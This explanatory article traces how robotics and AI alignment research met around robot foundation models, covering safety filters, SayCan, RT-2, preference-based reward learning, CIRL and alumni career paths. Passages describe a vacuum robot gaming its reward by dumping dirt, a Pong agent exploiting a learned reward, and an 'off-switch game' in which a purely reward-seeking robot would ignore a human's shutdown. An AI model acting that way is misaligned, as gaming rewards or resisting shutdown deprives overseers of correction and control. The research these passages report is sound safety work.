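# Robot foundation models and the contact between robotics and AI alignment researchers since 2023

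## Robot safety, AI alignment and robot foundation models at the start of 2023

A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that plans or produces a robot's actions across many tasks. Engineers usually build one from a language model like those behind chatbots, so a person can instruct the robot in ordinary words, such as "tidy the table". Development of these models sped up in 2023 and led two research communities to work on the same machines. Roboticists had spent decades keeping robots from injuring people nearby. AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend and value, and most of the systems they had studied produced text.

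Contact between robotics and AI alignment researchers has been patchy. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on the safety of vision-language-action robot models and found it scattered across robot learning, adversarial machine learning, AI alignment and autonomous-systems safety, "with limited cross-pollination".

### What safety meant in robotics

For most of the field's history, robot safety meant keeping robots from hitting people. Failed collision detection was the main danger from robots for several decades, according to *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit that launched in 2026. Engineers fenced robots off, slowed or stopped them when people came close, and limited how hard an arm could press on a person.

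Industrial standards turned these measures into requirements. The central standard is ISO 10218. At the start of 2023, its 2011 edition applied, alongside a separate specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), and it brought requirements for collaborative applications into the main standard. ANSI, the American standards body, lists a test method for the maximum force of certain robot arms among the changes. The new edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), applies to robots in industrial environments. It excludes household products, such as a home robot that clears a table, and service robots in places open to the public. ISO has a different standard for personal care robots.

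Control theorists wanted a proof, beyond compliance, that a particular machine could not reach a dangerous state. For example, an arm moving at speed *v* straight towards a stationary worker, with brakes that can slow it by at most *a*, needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 1 metre per second, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that distance is 25 centimetres, so the controller cannot prevent contact if the gap is any smaller. An engineer can work out all such combinations of speed and gap in advance and add a safety filter, a separate module that checks each action the robot plans and overrides any that would lead to an unsafe state.

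Hamilton-Jacobi reachability generalizes this calculation to systems with more variables and with disturbances that work against the controller. It gives a guarantee, provided that someone has written down the variables, the equations of motion and the set of unsafe states. PAISI describes the method as long confined to state spaces that people specified by hand. It is easy to specify that a gap of zero is unsafe, but much harder to specify that a soft toy on a hot stove is, because the harm comes from what the objects are. This problem is now called semantic safety.

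### What alignment researchers were working on

A language model learns from web text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If a model with only that training is asked which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, it may continue with a recipe or a list of similar questions, since the web contains both. The developer wants the model to warn a worried parent clearly without helping a poisoner. A limit on distance or speed can't define the difference between acceptable and unacceptable answers, so the developer has to convey it through examples, judgments or written rules.

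Four terms from this work recur in robotics papers.

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The model keeps much of what it learned but shifts towards the new examples, which for a chatbot might be conversations where the assistant declines dangerous requests.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts to collect more reward over time. Roboticists used it well before chatbots. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave a robot skill a reward of 1 when two of three human raters watching a video agreed that the robot had carried out the command, and 0 otherwise.

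In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model trains with that prediction as its reward. RLHF is one form of reward learning, which means inferring what a person wants from their choices, corrections or demonstrations. Robotics labs had also been developing reward learning.

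*Red teaming* is a search for inputs that make a system misbehave, so that its developer can fix the fault before someone exploits it. For a chatbot, testers mostly write prompts, such as a request for weapon instructions in the form of a short story.

Developers combine these techniques with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and guardrails (checks outside the main model that block or change unsafe outputs). PAISI considers this combination brittle in unusual contexts, such as very long conversations.

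### A language model that plans and calls skills

Robot software traditionally ran as a chain of modules for perception, planning and control. Language models were added to this chain at the planning stage, as in SayCan, a system that Ahn and colleagues built at Google. They gave a mobile robot in a kitchen 551 skills, each a short routine learned in advance and labeled with a phrase such as "find a sponge".

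The language model in SayCan does not write a free answer. It assigns every label a probability of being a useful next step for the instruction. A separate function, which the team trained by reinforcement learning, estimates the probability that the skill would succeed from where the robot is now. The program multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

score of a skill = *p*(label is a useful next step | instruction) × *p*(skill succeeds | current state)

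Suppose the instruction is "tidy the table", an empty can is on the table and the sponge is in another room. In this invented example, the language model scores "pick up the sponge" at 0.5 and "pick up the can" at 0.3, and the estimated chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying the two gives 0.025 for the sponge and 0.27 for the can, so the robot picks up the can. The program then adds that step to the text and scores all the skills again, repeating until "done" scores highest.

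Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 kitchen tasks and found that the success estimates nearly doubled performance compared with versions that lacked them. The system produced a readable list of steps, which the team counted as an advantage. However, it could use only skills that had already been trained, so it could not wipe a table unless someone had trained a wiping skill. The language model also had no visual input. Google DeepMind pointed out in July 2023 that planners like SayCan relied entirely on language. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, removes that limit because the planner can work from a picture of the table.

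### A single model from camera to motor

The other arrangement has no list of skills. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) named the category in July 2023 and presented a robot model made by fine-tuning existing vision-language models.

The raw material is demonstrations. In the usual procedure a person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the commands, and somebody attaches a description of the task. The RT-2 team used demonstrations that 13 robots had produced over 17 months in an office kitchen. The training objective, behaviour cloning, is the same for most VLAs, and Li and colleagues write it as

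*L*(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *l*) ]

Here *l* is the instruction, *o*₁ to *o*ₜ are the observations up to moment *t*, *a*ₜ is the demonstrator's action at *t*, and π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to that action. Training makes the demonstrated actions more probable. The formula has no term for harm, so any caution the trained model has must come from the demonstrations or from the VLM's earlier training.

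A VLM outputs tokens, so the team had to turn movements into tokens. They divided the range of each continuous movement into 256 equal steps and recorded each movement as a step number. One action became eight integers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217" (Google DeepMind, 2023): a flag to stop or continue, three numbers for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. In one of the two VLMs, the team reassigned the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary to represent these numbers. During robot tasks, the model could output only valid action tokens.

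Given the instruction "tidy the table", the program sends the model the current camera image and asks what the robot should do to tidy the table. The model returns eight integers, the arm moves slightly, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, too many for a computer on the robot, so it ran in the cloud at one to three cycles a second.

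RT-2's developers kept web images and text in the training data, which improved performance. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 put objects on icons that did not appear in the robot data and, when prompted to reason in steps, picked out a rock as an improvised hammer. Its physical skills were limited to those in the demonstrations. At least in these tests, knowledge of meanings transferred from web data to the robot's movements, so it is reasonable to ask whether knowledge of hazards does too.

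Later designs often generate movements with a separate action module. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) distinguishes models that write actions as tokens, such as RT-2 and the open-source OpenVLA, from those that attach a dedicated network for continuous movement, such as π₀ and GR00T N1. In π₀, that network starts with random numbers and uses the VLM's processing of the image and instruction to refine them into a short sequence of smooth movements. Recent VLAs tend towards this second design, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026). One reason is that token-based models produce the numbers of an action one after another, which is slow for fine control, whereas a separate module can run at a different rate from the large VLM.

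Both designs have side effects that are relevant to safety. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, review evidence that fine-tuning a VLM and its action module together on movement data can weaken the model's ability to follow language. To avoid this, engineers can freeze the VLM or block the action module's training signal from reaching it. If they do neither, the model would presumably also get worse at following safety rules given in words. Many VLAs also output a sequence of movements from one observation, and Li and colleagues point out that the robot acts blind until the next image arrives.

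The two arrangements have since merged. Stulp and colleagues describe π₀.₅, a VLA that turns "clean the bedroom" into an internal subtask such as "pick up the pillow" before it moves. Google DeepMind uses two models, a VLM and a VLA. Its robotics team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of the instruction "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". The VLM checks the itinerary and the weather forecast and issues "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and the VLA splits that into pieces of a few seconds each. For the table, the VLM might issue "put the can in the bin", the VLA would move the arm, and the VLM would check the result before issuing the next step. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that can hand movement to any VLA a developer connects to it. Gemini Robotics 2.5, of November 2026, also keeps planning and movement in separate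 models, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

The division also determines where each field's tools apply. A planner writes its steps as sentences, and alignment researchers have many methods for training models to write sentences and for checking the results. A safety filter works on the robot's movements, regardless of how the robot chose them. A plain VLA goes from image to motor command without producing a sentence to check, although some newer ones, including Gemini Robotics 1.5, can write out their next steps before moving.

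### Shared vocabulary and shared methods

The word "alignment" can make the two fields seem closer than they are. In the survey by Li and colleagues, it sometimes means training a model on human preferences, as an alignment researcher would expect, and sometimes means the match between image features and words inside a model, which is unrelated to human values.

The criteria used here to distinguish shared vocabulary from shared methods are this reference's own, not a standard in either field. Shared vocabulary means only that both fields use the same word, with different procedures or goals behind it. A shared method is a technique from one field that researchers in the other run, measure and adapt. An alignment technique meets this definition when somebody has tried it on robots or robot models and reported an effect, and tests closer to a moving physical robot count for more. The strongest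 evidence is a technique that one field has changed for its own purposes and the field it came from has taken up again in the changed form, because by that point each field has learned from the other.

PAISI, which raises money for work of this kind and so has an interest in the answer, names three transfers "that have already produced results". Researchers have applied steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs, to VLAs. They have extended reachability analysis from hand-written variables to representations that a model learns. They have also adapted chatbot tests based on a constitution, a list of rules in natural language, into questions about physical hazards. All three are candidates for shared methods, but the last is the weakest because answering a question about a hot stove is different from keeping a toy off it.

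## Interactive robotics labs, 2016 to 2026: learning what people want, and where the researchers went

Robotics and AI alignment shared a technique, reward learning from comparisons, before any robot ran on a language model. A person watches two versions of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one. After enough choices, a program can estimate what the person values and train the robot accordingly. Interactive robotics labs, which study how robots should act around people, applied the technique to driving. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to simulated robots and video games, and chatbot training now uses it too.

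### Learning a reward from choices

A robot that learns by reinforcement needs a numerical reward, and most everyday goals are hard to turn into one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of cleaning a table, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. If the formula only roughly captures "clean", the robot can learn to score well on it without satisfying the person who wanted the table cleaned.

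Demonstrations avoid the need to write a reward formula, but people can't always give them. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of robot arms with many joints and aggressive driving manoeuvres. People also struggle to say how much reward a particular movement deserves, but find it easier to choose between two movements.

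To learn from such choices, the program needs an assumption about how people make them. The usual one is

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where A and B are two trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) and R is the total reward that each one earns according to the person's own values. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is better by 1 the person picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, 95% of the time. The formula therefore allows for mistakes, and it makes them rarer as the difference grows. Statisticians know it as the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which a difference in points predicts who will win.

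Suppose a robot is tidying a table while a person sits there. Its program describes each movement by the number of objects cleared per minute and the distance between the arm and the person's hand, in units of 10 centimetres. The reward is a weighted sum of these two features, with starting weights of 1 for speed and 0.5 for distance. Movement A clears 3 objects a minute at a distance of 1 unit, and movement B clears 2 at a distance of 3 units.

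R(A) = 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5

R(B) = 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5

The program has no idea which one the person will choose. She picks B. The program then moves the weights in the direction that makes her choice more probable, by adding

step size × (1 − P(B)) × (features of B − features of A)

With a step size of 0.2, the weights change by 0.2 × 0.5 × (−1, 2), or (−0.1, 0.2), to 0.9 for speed and 0.7 for distance. B now scores 3.9 and A scores 3.4, and the formula gives a 62% chance that she would pick B again. If P(B) had already been close to 1, the term 1 − P(B) would have been close to zero and the weights would hardly have changed.

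The new weights also apply to movements she has never seen. Suppose movement C clears 4 objects a minute at 2 units and movement D clears 1 at 4 units. The chance that she prefers C is 88% under the starting weights and 79% under the updated ones. If she does pick C, the weights move part of the way back, to about 1.03 and 0.61. After two answers, the estimated weight on distance is higher than it was at the start, but not high enough to justify a very slow robot.

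Asking someone to choose between two options yields at most one bit of information. Twenty such questions can therefore distinguish at most about a million possible sets of values, and far fewer if they are badly chosen, so much of the robotics research concerned which questions to ask.

### Driving at Berkeley, simulated robots at OpenAI and DeepMind

Dorsa Sadigh was finishing her PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, when she and her colleagues published their method in July 2017. Their program treats every possible set of weights as a hypothesis and spreads probability over all of them, rather than keeping a single estimate. Sadigh and her colleagues write that it constructs each question so that the answer will remove as much of the remaining volume of hypotheses as possible.

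For example, suppose the program is distinguishing between only two types of passenger, cautious and hurried, and starts by giving each a 50% probability. It could show the passenger two lane changes, one into a wide gap and one into a narrow gap. A cautious passenger would pick the wide gap 90% of the time and a hurried one 10% of the time. If the passenger picks the wide gap, the probability that she is cautious rises to 90%. If the program instead showed a safe lane change and a crash, both types would reject the crash, so the program would learn nothing.

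Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how many questions their method needs to converge. In a driving domain, the method found the right reward faster than methods that don't choose their questions actively and methods that don't construct new ones. They also ran a user study.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would scale. Their system runs three processes at once. An agent acts in a simulated world and trains by reinforcement learning on a predicted reward. The system shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and for each pair the person picks one clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network learns to predict these choices with the formula above, and its output is the agent's reward. Earlier work of this type, by Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and 2014, assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features,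 as in the tidying example. Christiano and colleagues needed no such features for their robots or games.

They adjusted the formula to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer therefore never exceeds 95%, and a single mistake on an obvious pair has a limited effect. They also trained three reward predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. This was a cruder way of choosing questions than Sadigh and colleagues' method, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

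The tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of clips, spending 3 to 5 seconds on each pair. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari agents used about 5,500 comparisons, and their results were more mixed. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In another test, the researchers made 900 comparisons in under an hour, and a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, which nobody knew how to specify as a reward.

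The evidence for human feedback is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Each robot result with real people comes from a single training run, while the curves it is compared with average five runs. On two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback instead of a contractor. The cost figures are more reliable. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

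In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start and then let the agent train without further feedback. The agent sometimes found strange ways to earn reward, because the reward predictor had learned only from clips of early behaviour. In the game Pong, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. The team concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, a finding relevant to later systems that learn from preferences.

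RLHF for chatbots uses the same loop, with written answers in place of the clips. Suppose a parent asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas, and the reward model scores a clear warning 2.0 and a mixing recipe 0.5. The same formula predicts that a rater will prefer the warning 82% of the time. Chatbot training starts with a model that can already write, whereas the simulated robots started with random movements. The chatbot procedure also had other precursors. Khanh Nguyen, a fellow at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, had worked on reinforcement learning from human ratings of generated text, according to the center's *Our People* page.

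Robotics and alignment researchers developed this method from common sources, and alignment did not get it from robotics. Sadigh's and Christiano's teams published a month apart in 2017. Christiano's team does not cite the driving work and traces its approach to 2012 machine learning research by Akrour and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues. A 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, groups both 2017 papers with work by Yuchen Cui and the roboticist Scott Niekum as methods that infer a reward from preferences.

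Still, reward learning from comparisons meets the definition of a shared method, since researchers in both fields ran, measured and changed it. It has since returned to robotics in its new form, with roboticists now training VLAs on human preferences. An early example is a 2024 paper by Ran Tian, Andrea Bajcsy and others, listed among the CMU Intent Lab's publications. It is about learning rewards for camera-guided robots from as little feedback as possible, which the title describes as "alignment".

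### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Comparisons limit what a person can express, since they can only answer the question the program asks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had set out a more general problem a year earlier, which it called "value alignment", in the sense alignment researchers use. The four researchers were all at Berkeley and included the roboticists Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, and Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Their funding also came from both sides, with money from the US defence research agency DARPA and a Berkeley self-driving programme alongside grants from the Center and the Future of Life Institute.

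Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with a robot vacuum cleaner. If it is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, is meant to avoid this by inferring, from a person's behavior, which reward would explain it. They found two faults in the technique. First, a robot that copies a person's reward would try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. Second, the technique assumes the person acts as though nobody were watching. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently is a worse teacher than someone who explains the steps, shows the robot where the spare coffee is and lets it try.

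Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game with two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the human learns a parameter θ that describes what she wants, while the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. At every step both players observe the situation, act, and receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *s* is the situation, *a*ᴴ the human's action and *a*ᴿ the robot's. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to find out what the human wants, and she benefits from teaching it.

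Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see part of the situation. If there are 100 possible situations and 10 possible values of θ, the planner has 1,000 hidden states to reason about. They also proved that an optimal robot can choose its actions using only the current situation and its current beliefs about θ, without remembering everything the human has done.

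In their main example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples and earns 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1.00, which is 0.02 less. The robot then infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

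Two staples from her and 90 from the robot are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each from her and 50 of each from the robot are worth 1 + 50 = 51. These totals are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. A person acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The example shows that expert behaviour is not always the best demonstration, and that a robot that assumes it is watching an expert can misread a person who is trying to teach it.

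The team tested the idea on a simulated robot that moved around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn rewards. A demonstrator that took the robot's learning into account would visit several good spots so that the robot learned about all of them. It did better on every measure than a demonstrator that simply headed for the best spot. Both demonstrators were programs, so the result doesn't show that people teach this way. A second experiment varied how competent the robot assumed the human to be, and the robot did best with an intermediate assumption. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and it could not tell many different goals apart when it assumed perfection.

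CIRL has been difficult to apply because of the computation it requires and its assumptions about people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their reduction to a POMDP assumes somebody can program both players to follow a joint strategy, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". The planner also has to choose an action for the human for every possible θ. With 3 actions and 10 values of θ, it has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such plans to consider at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Its method also doesn't require a perfectly rational human. On the larger problems this made solvable, the simulated human again taught the robot, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

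The definition limits the game to one human, whose θ never changes. A robot that tidies a shared kitchen has to deal with several people who disagree and change their minds.

In related work in 2017, Hadfield-Menell and his advisers described an "off-switch game". According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, they showed that a robot that is uncertain about the value of its actions is more likely to let a human turn it off. As an invented example, suppose an action is worth +10 with a probability of 80% and −20 with a probability of 20%. If the robot goes ahead, it can expect 8 − 4 = 4. If it waits for a human who stops only the harmful cases, it can expect 8. A robot that is sure of the +10 gains nothing by waiting. The argument depends on the human's judgment. If she pressed the switch at random half of the time, waiting would be worth 2, and a robot that cared only about the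 reward would do better to ignore her.

CIRL gave both fields a precise statement of the problem, but there is a much weaker case for calling its algorithms a shared method than there is for comparisons. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could be seen as a CIRL game in which the human can only state preferences, but they did not solve a CIRL game to build their system. The work that made CIRL games easier to solve came from the Berkeley group that introduced CIRL.

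### Where the researchers went

The careers of the people behind these papers also show contact between the fields, and Anca Dragan's is the clearest case. Dragan, who co-wrote both the CIRL paper and the driving paper, took a PhD in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University. Her early work included a method for finding the motion that best communicates a robot's intention. At Berkeley she founded the InterACT Lab, which began with algorithms for human-robot interaction. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley and as Director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind (*Anca Dragan*), which builds both chatbots and robot models.

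Her lab now treats aligning robots and aligning language models as one problem. The profile *anca dragan*, from the University of California research institute CITRIS, uses "alignment" for agents of every kind, "be they robots, cars, large language models or recommendation systems". Much of her recent work concerns text. The bibliography *Anca D. Dragan* includes two 2025 papers on the safety of advanced AI, one of them about whether people can monitor the written reasoning of language models. Dragan also supervised Jessy Lin's Berkeley thesis, *Collaborative Language Agents*, with the language researcher Daniel Klein (*Ph.D. Dissertations*, 2026).

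Dylan Hadfield-Menell also moved from robotics towards alignment. He did a master's degree at MIT with Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, who work on robot planning. His research turned towards AI safety during his PhD at Berkeley, which he did from 2013 to 2020 with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. He was due to start as an assistant professor at MIT in July 2021.

Others kept working on robots and used the vocabulary of alignment. Andreea Bobu finished her PhD with Dragan in 2023, with a thesis called *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*. She then worked at the Boston Dynamics AI Institute and moved to MIT in autumn 2024. According to MATS's *Andreea Bobu*, her lab there develops autonomous agents whose behaviour matches what people expect. She is also a mentor at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, so she passes ideas from robotics on to trainees who may go on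 to work mainly on language models.

Jaime Fisac did his PhD at Berkeley from 2013 to 2018. He worked with Dragan, Hadfield-Menell and others on solving CIRL games using models of how people actually teach, and he also researched collision avoidance. He then worked at the self-driving company Waymo and became an assistant professor of electrical engineering at Princeton. He has argued that work on safe human-centred robots in the short term will give insights into the long-term safety of AI. In 2024 he and Andrea Bajcsy, who directs the Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon, published "Human-AI Safety: A Descendant of Generative AI and Control Systems Safety". Both have since worked on safety filters.

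Sadigh went to Stanford, where she runs ILIAD, a lab that studies AI agents that interact with people and with each other. She is an associate professor and is on partial leave from June 2025 to the end of May 2027, according to Stanford's *Dorsa Sadigh*. ILIAD is still mainly a robotics lab, and most of its current PhD students work on robot learning or manipulation.

Only a few of the students in these groups left robotics for safety work on language models. Lawrence Chan, a former PhD student of Dragan and Russell, worked at the AI safety lab Redwood Research and since January 2023 has evaluated language models at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Minae Kwon and Andy Shih, both PhD students of Sadigh, went to Anthropic after finishing in 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford ILIAD's *People* page. The page doesn't list their job titles, so they may or may not work on alignment.

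### Counting the alumni

If interactive robotics labs regularly led people into alignment, a good share of their graduates would hold alignment jobs. The count below covers everyone listed on a lab's own alumni page as a former PhD student, postdoc or research fellow. A person counts as working on alignment if the page lists them on a safety or alignment team, or at an organization that exists for AI safety research, training or evaluation. If the page gives only a company that develops language models, the person goes into a separate column, because such companies hire for many other jobs and Google DeepMind also builds robots. Professors go under "elsewhere" whatever their research, which leaves Hadfield-Menell out of the alignment count.

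| Lab or centre | People counted | Named safety or alignment post | Language-model developer, team not named | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford ILIAD | 13 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| CMU Intent Lab | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 18 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

No such count exists for InterACT, so this section can describe Dragan's students only as individual cases. This is a serious gap, because the account of robotics researchers moving into alignment is mainly about her lab.

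Between zero and four of the two robotics labs' 15 alumni work in alignment. The four who might are all from ILIAD. Kwon and Shih are at Anthropic, and two others are at Google DeepMind. ILIAD's other nine alumni went to three universities, three robotics employers, two trading firms and Cursor, which makes coding software. Both of the Intent Lab's PhD alumni went into self-driving, one at the delivery-vehicle company Nuro and the other, Ran Tian, in a research group at NVIDIA. Tian's thesis was called *Towards Safe & Aligned Embodied AI in the Era of Robotics Foundation Models*.

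The Center for Human-Compatible AI has a much higher share, 8 out of 18, but it exists to work on alignment. Of the eight, only Chan has an adviser on record there from interactive robotics. Russell supervised Daniel Filan, now at MATS, and Sam Toyer, now on OpenAI's model safety team. Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, began his PhD in program synthesis and joined the Center in his fourth year because he had become convinced that building safe AI was important. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, studied how to specify rewards for reinforcement learning. People like these might well have gone into alignment without a robotics lab.

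The count has weaknesses besides its size. Erdem Bıyık appears in two rows because he did his PhD with Sadigh and a postdoc at Berkeley. Some entries are out of date. The Center's page still lists Sadigh as an assistant professor and describes Hadfield-Menell's 2021 start at MIT as a future event. ILIAD lists only the first job each person took after leaving the lab.

### The pull of language-model jobs

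Another explanation for the moves to Anthropic and Google DeepMind is that language model developers were hiring heavily from every part of machine learning. The dates when ILIAD's alumni left fit this explanation. The three who left between 2020 and 2022 went to two universities and a trading firm. Of the ten who left from 2023 onwards, four went to Anthropic or Google DeepMind and one went to Cursor.

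A comparison with Stanford's IRIS Lab, a robot-learning lab that did not specialize in interaction with people, supports the same conclusion. Of the first ten PhD alumni listed in its *Lab Members*, four went to Google or Google DeepMind and one to OpenAI. ILIAD's share was lower, at four out of 13, whereas it should be higher if learning what people want was what led roboticists to these companies. With numbers this small, though, the difference may mean nothing.

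Language-model jobs did not draw everyone, however. The Berkeley AI Research Lab profiled 37 members of its PhD class of 2026 (BAIR, 2026), and 20 of them name a next employer or university. Six are going to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral or Thinking Machines Lab, all of which develop language models, and none of the six describes any research on robots. Four others are going to companies that build robots or self-driving cars, including two at Physical Intelligence, the company behind π₀. In that year at least, most of the roboticists with jobs were staying in robotics, which by then had its own foundation models and start-ups.

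Of the six, Niklas Lauffer comes closest to being an alignment hire from robotics. He studied safety and reinforcement learning with Russell and with Sanjit Seshia, who co-authored the 2017 driving paper, and he is joining Google DeepMind as a research scientist. None of the 37 lists Dragan as an adviser.

Some researchers also moved in the other direction. Bıyık learned to elicit people's preferences at Stanford, spent a year at Berkeley with Russell and Dragan, and took a post at the University of Southern California, where he works on robots that learn from several types of human feedback. Thanard Kurutach did his PhD with Abbeel and Russell at Berkeley and went on to the self-driving company Cruise. Both had trained as roboticists before or during their time at the Center, so they were returning to their own field. None of the alumni in the table left an alignment team at a language-model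 company for a robotics lab.

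## 2023: language models as robot planners that ask for help

Classical robot planners need an engineer to specify the possible actions and constraints in advance, and they can't plan for requests outside that specification. A language model produces a plausible next step for almost any request. This made robots much easier to instruct, but a robot could also receive a wrong step with no sign that it was wrong.

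### Planners that never asked

SayCan, the Google system that scored a fixed list of skills, had both properties. In a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of its plans correct and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When Ahn and colleagues replaced its language model, PaLM, with FLAN, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 70%, which suggests that a better language model improves the robot's planning.

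The language model also caused 65% of SayCan's errors. It had trouble with negation ("bring me a snack that isn't an apple") and with ambiguous references, such as a request for a drink with caffeine. SayCan runs its top-scoring skill even when the best two scores are nearly tied, such as 0.31 and 0.30, and asking the person would be more sensible.

Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as the next best systems with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. On skills absent from the robot data, its best version succeeded more than three times as often as its predecessor, RT-1. But RT-2 could output only movement tokens during robot tasks, so it could not reply with a question.

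Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave an example of the hazard. Someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model can confidently choose the metal one, which could damage the microwave or start a fire. A safety filter that only prevents collisions would let the robot put the metal bowl in.

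Researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind presented their method, KnowNo, at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2023. Four of them had worked on SayCan, and another, Dorsa Sadigh, had developed reward learning from comparisons for driving.

### The next step as a multiple-choice question

KnowNo gives the language model a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. The model writes four different options for the next step, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then shows the model all five options and reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token.

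Using letters makes the five scores comparable, because each letter is a single token. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it depends heavily on the number of tokens, and a long description of the right step can score lower than a short description of a wrong one.

A language model's confidence scores may be badly calibrated. For example, it might give 0.9 to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed well before language models, deals with this by checking the scores on cases with known answers.

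### Setting the threshold

The team collects *N* calibration cases and labels the right option in each. For case *i*, it calculates how badly the model's score fits the right answer:

κᵢ = 1 − f̂(xᵢ)_yᵢ

Here *xᵢ* is the description with its list of options, *yᵢ* is the right option and f̂ is the model's score for it. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. The threshold value is

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N quantile of κ₁, …, κ_N

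where the brackets mean rounding up. In practice, this means sorting the κ values and taking the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. In a new situation *x*, the robot keeps every option that scores high enough:

C(x) = { y : f̂(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂ }

If exactly one option passes, the robot carries it out. If more than one passes, it asks a person to choose among them.

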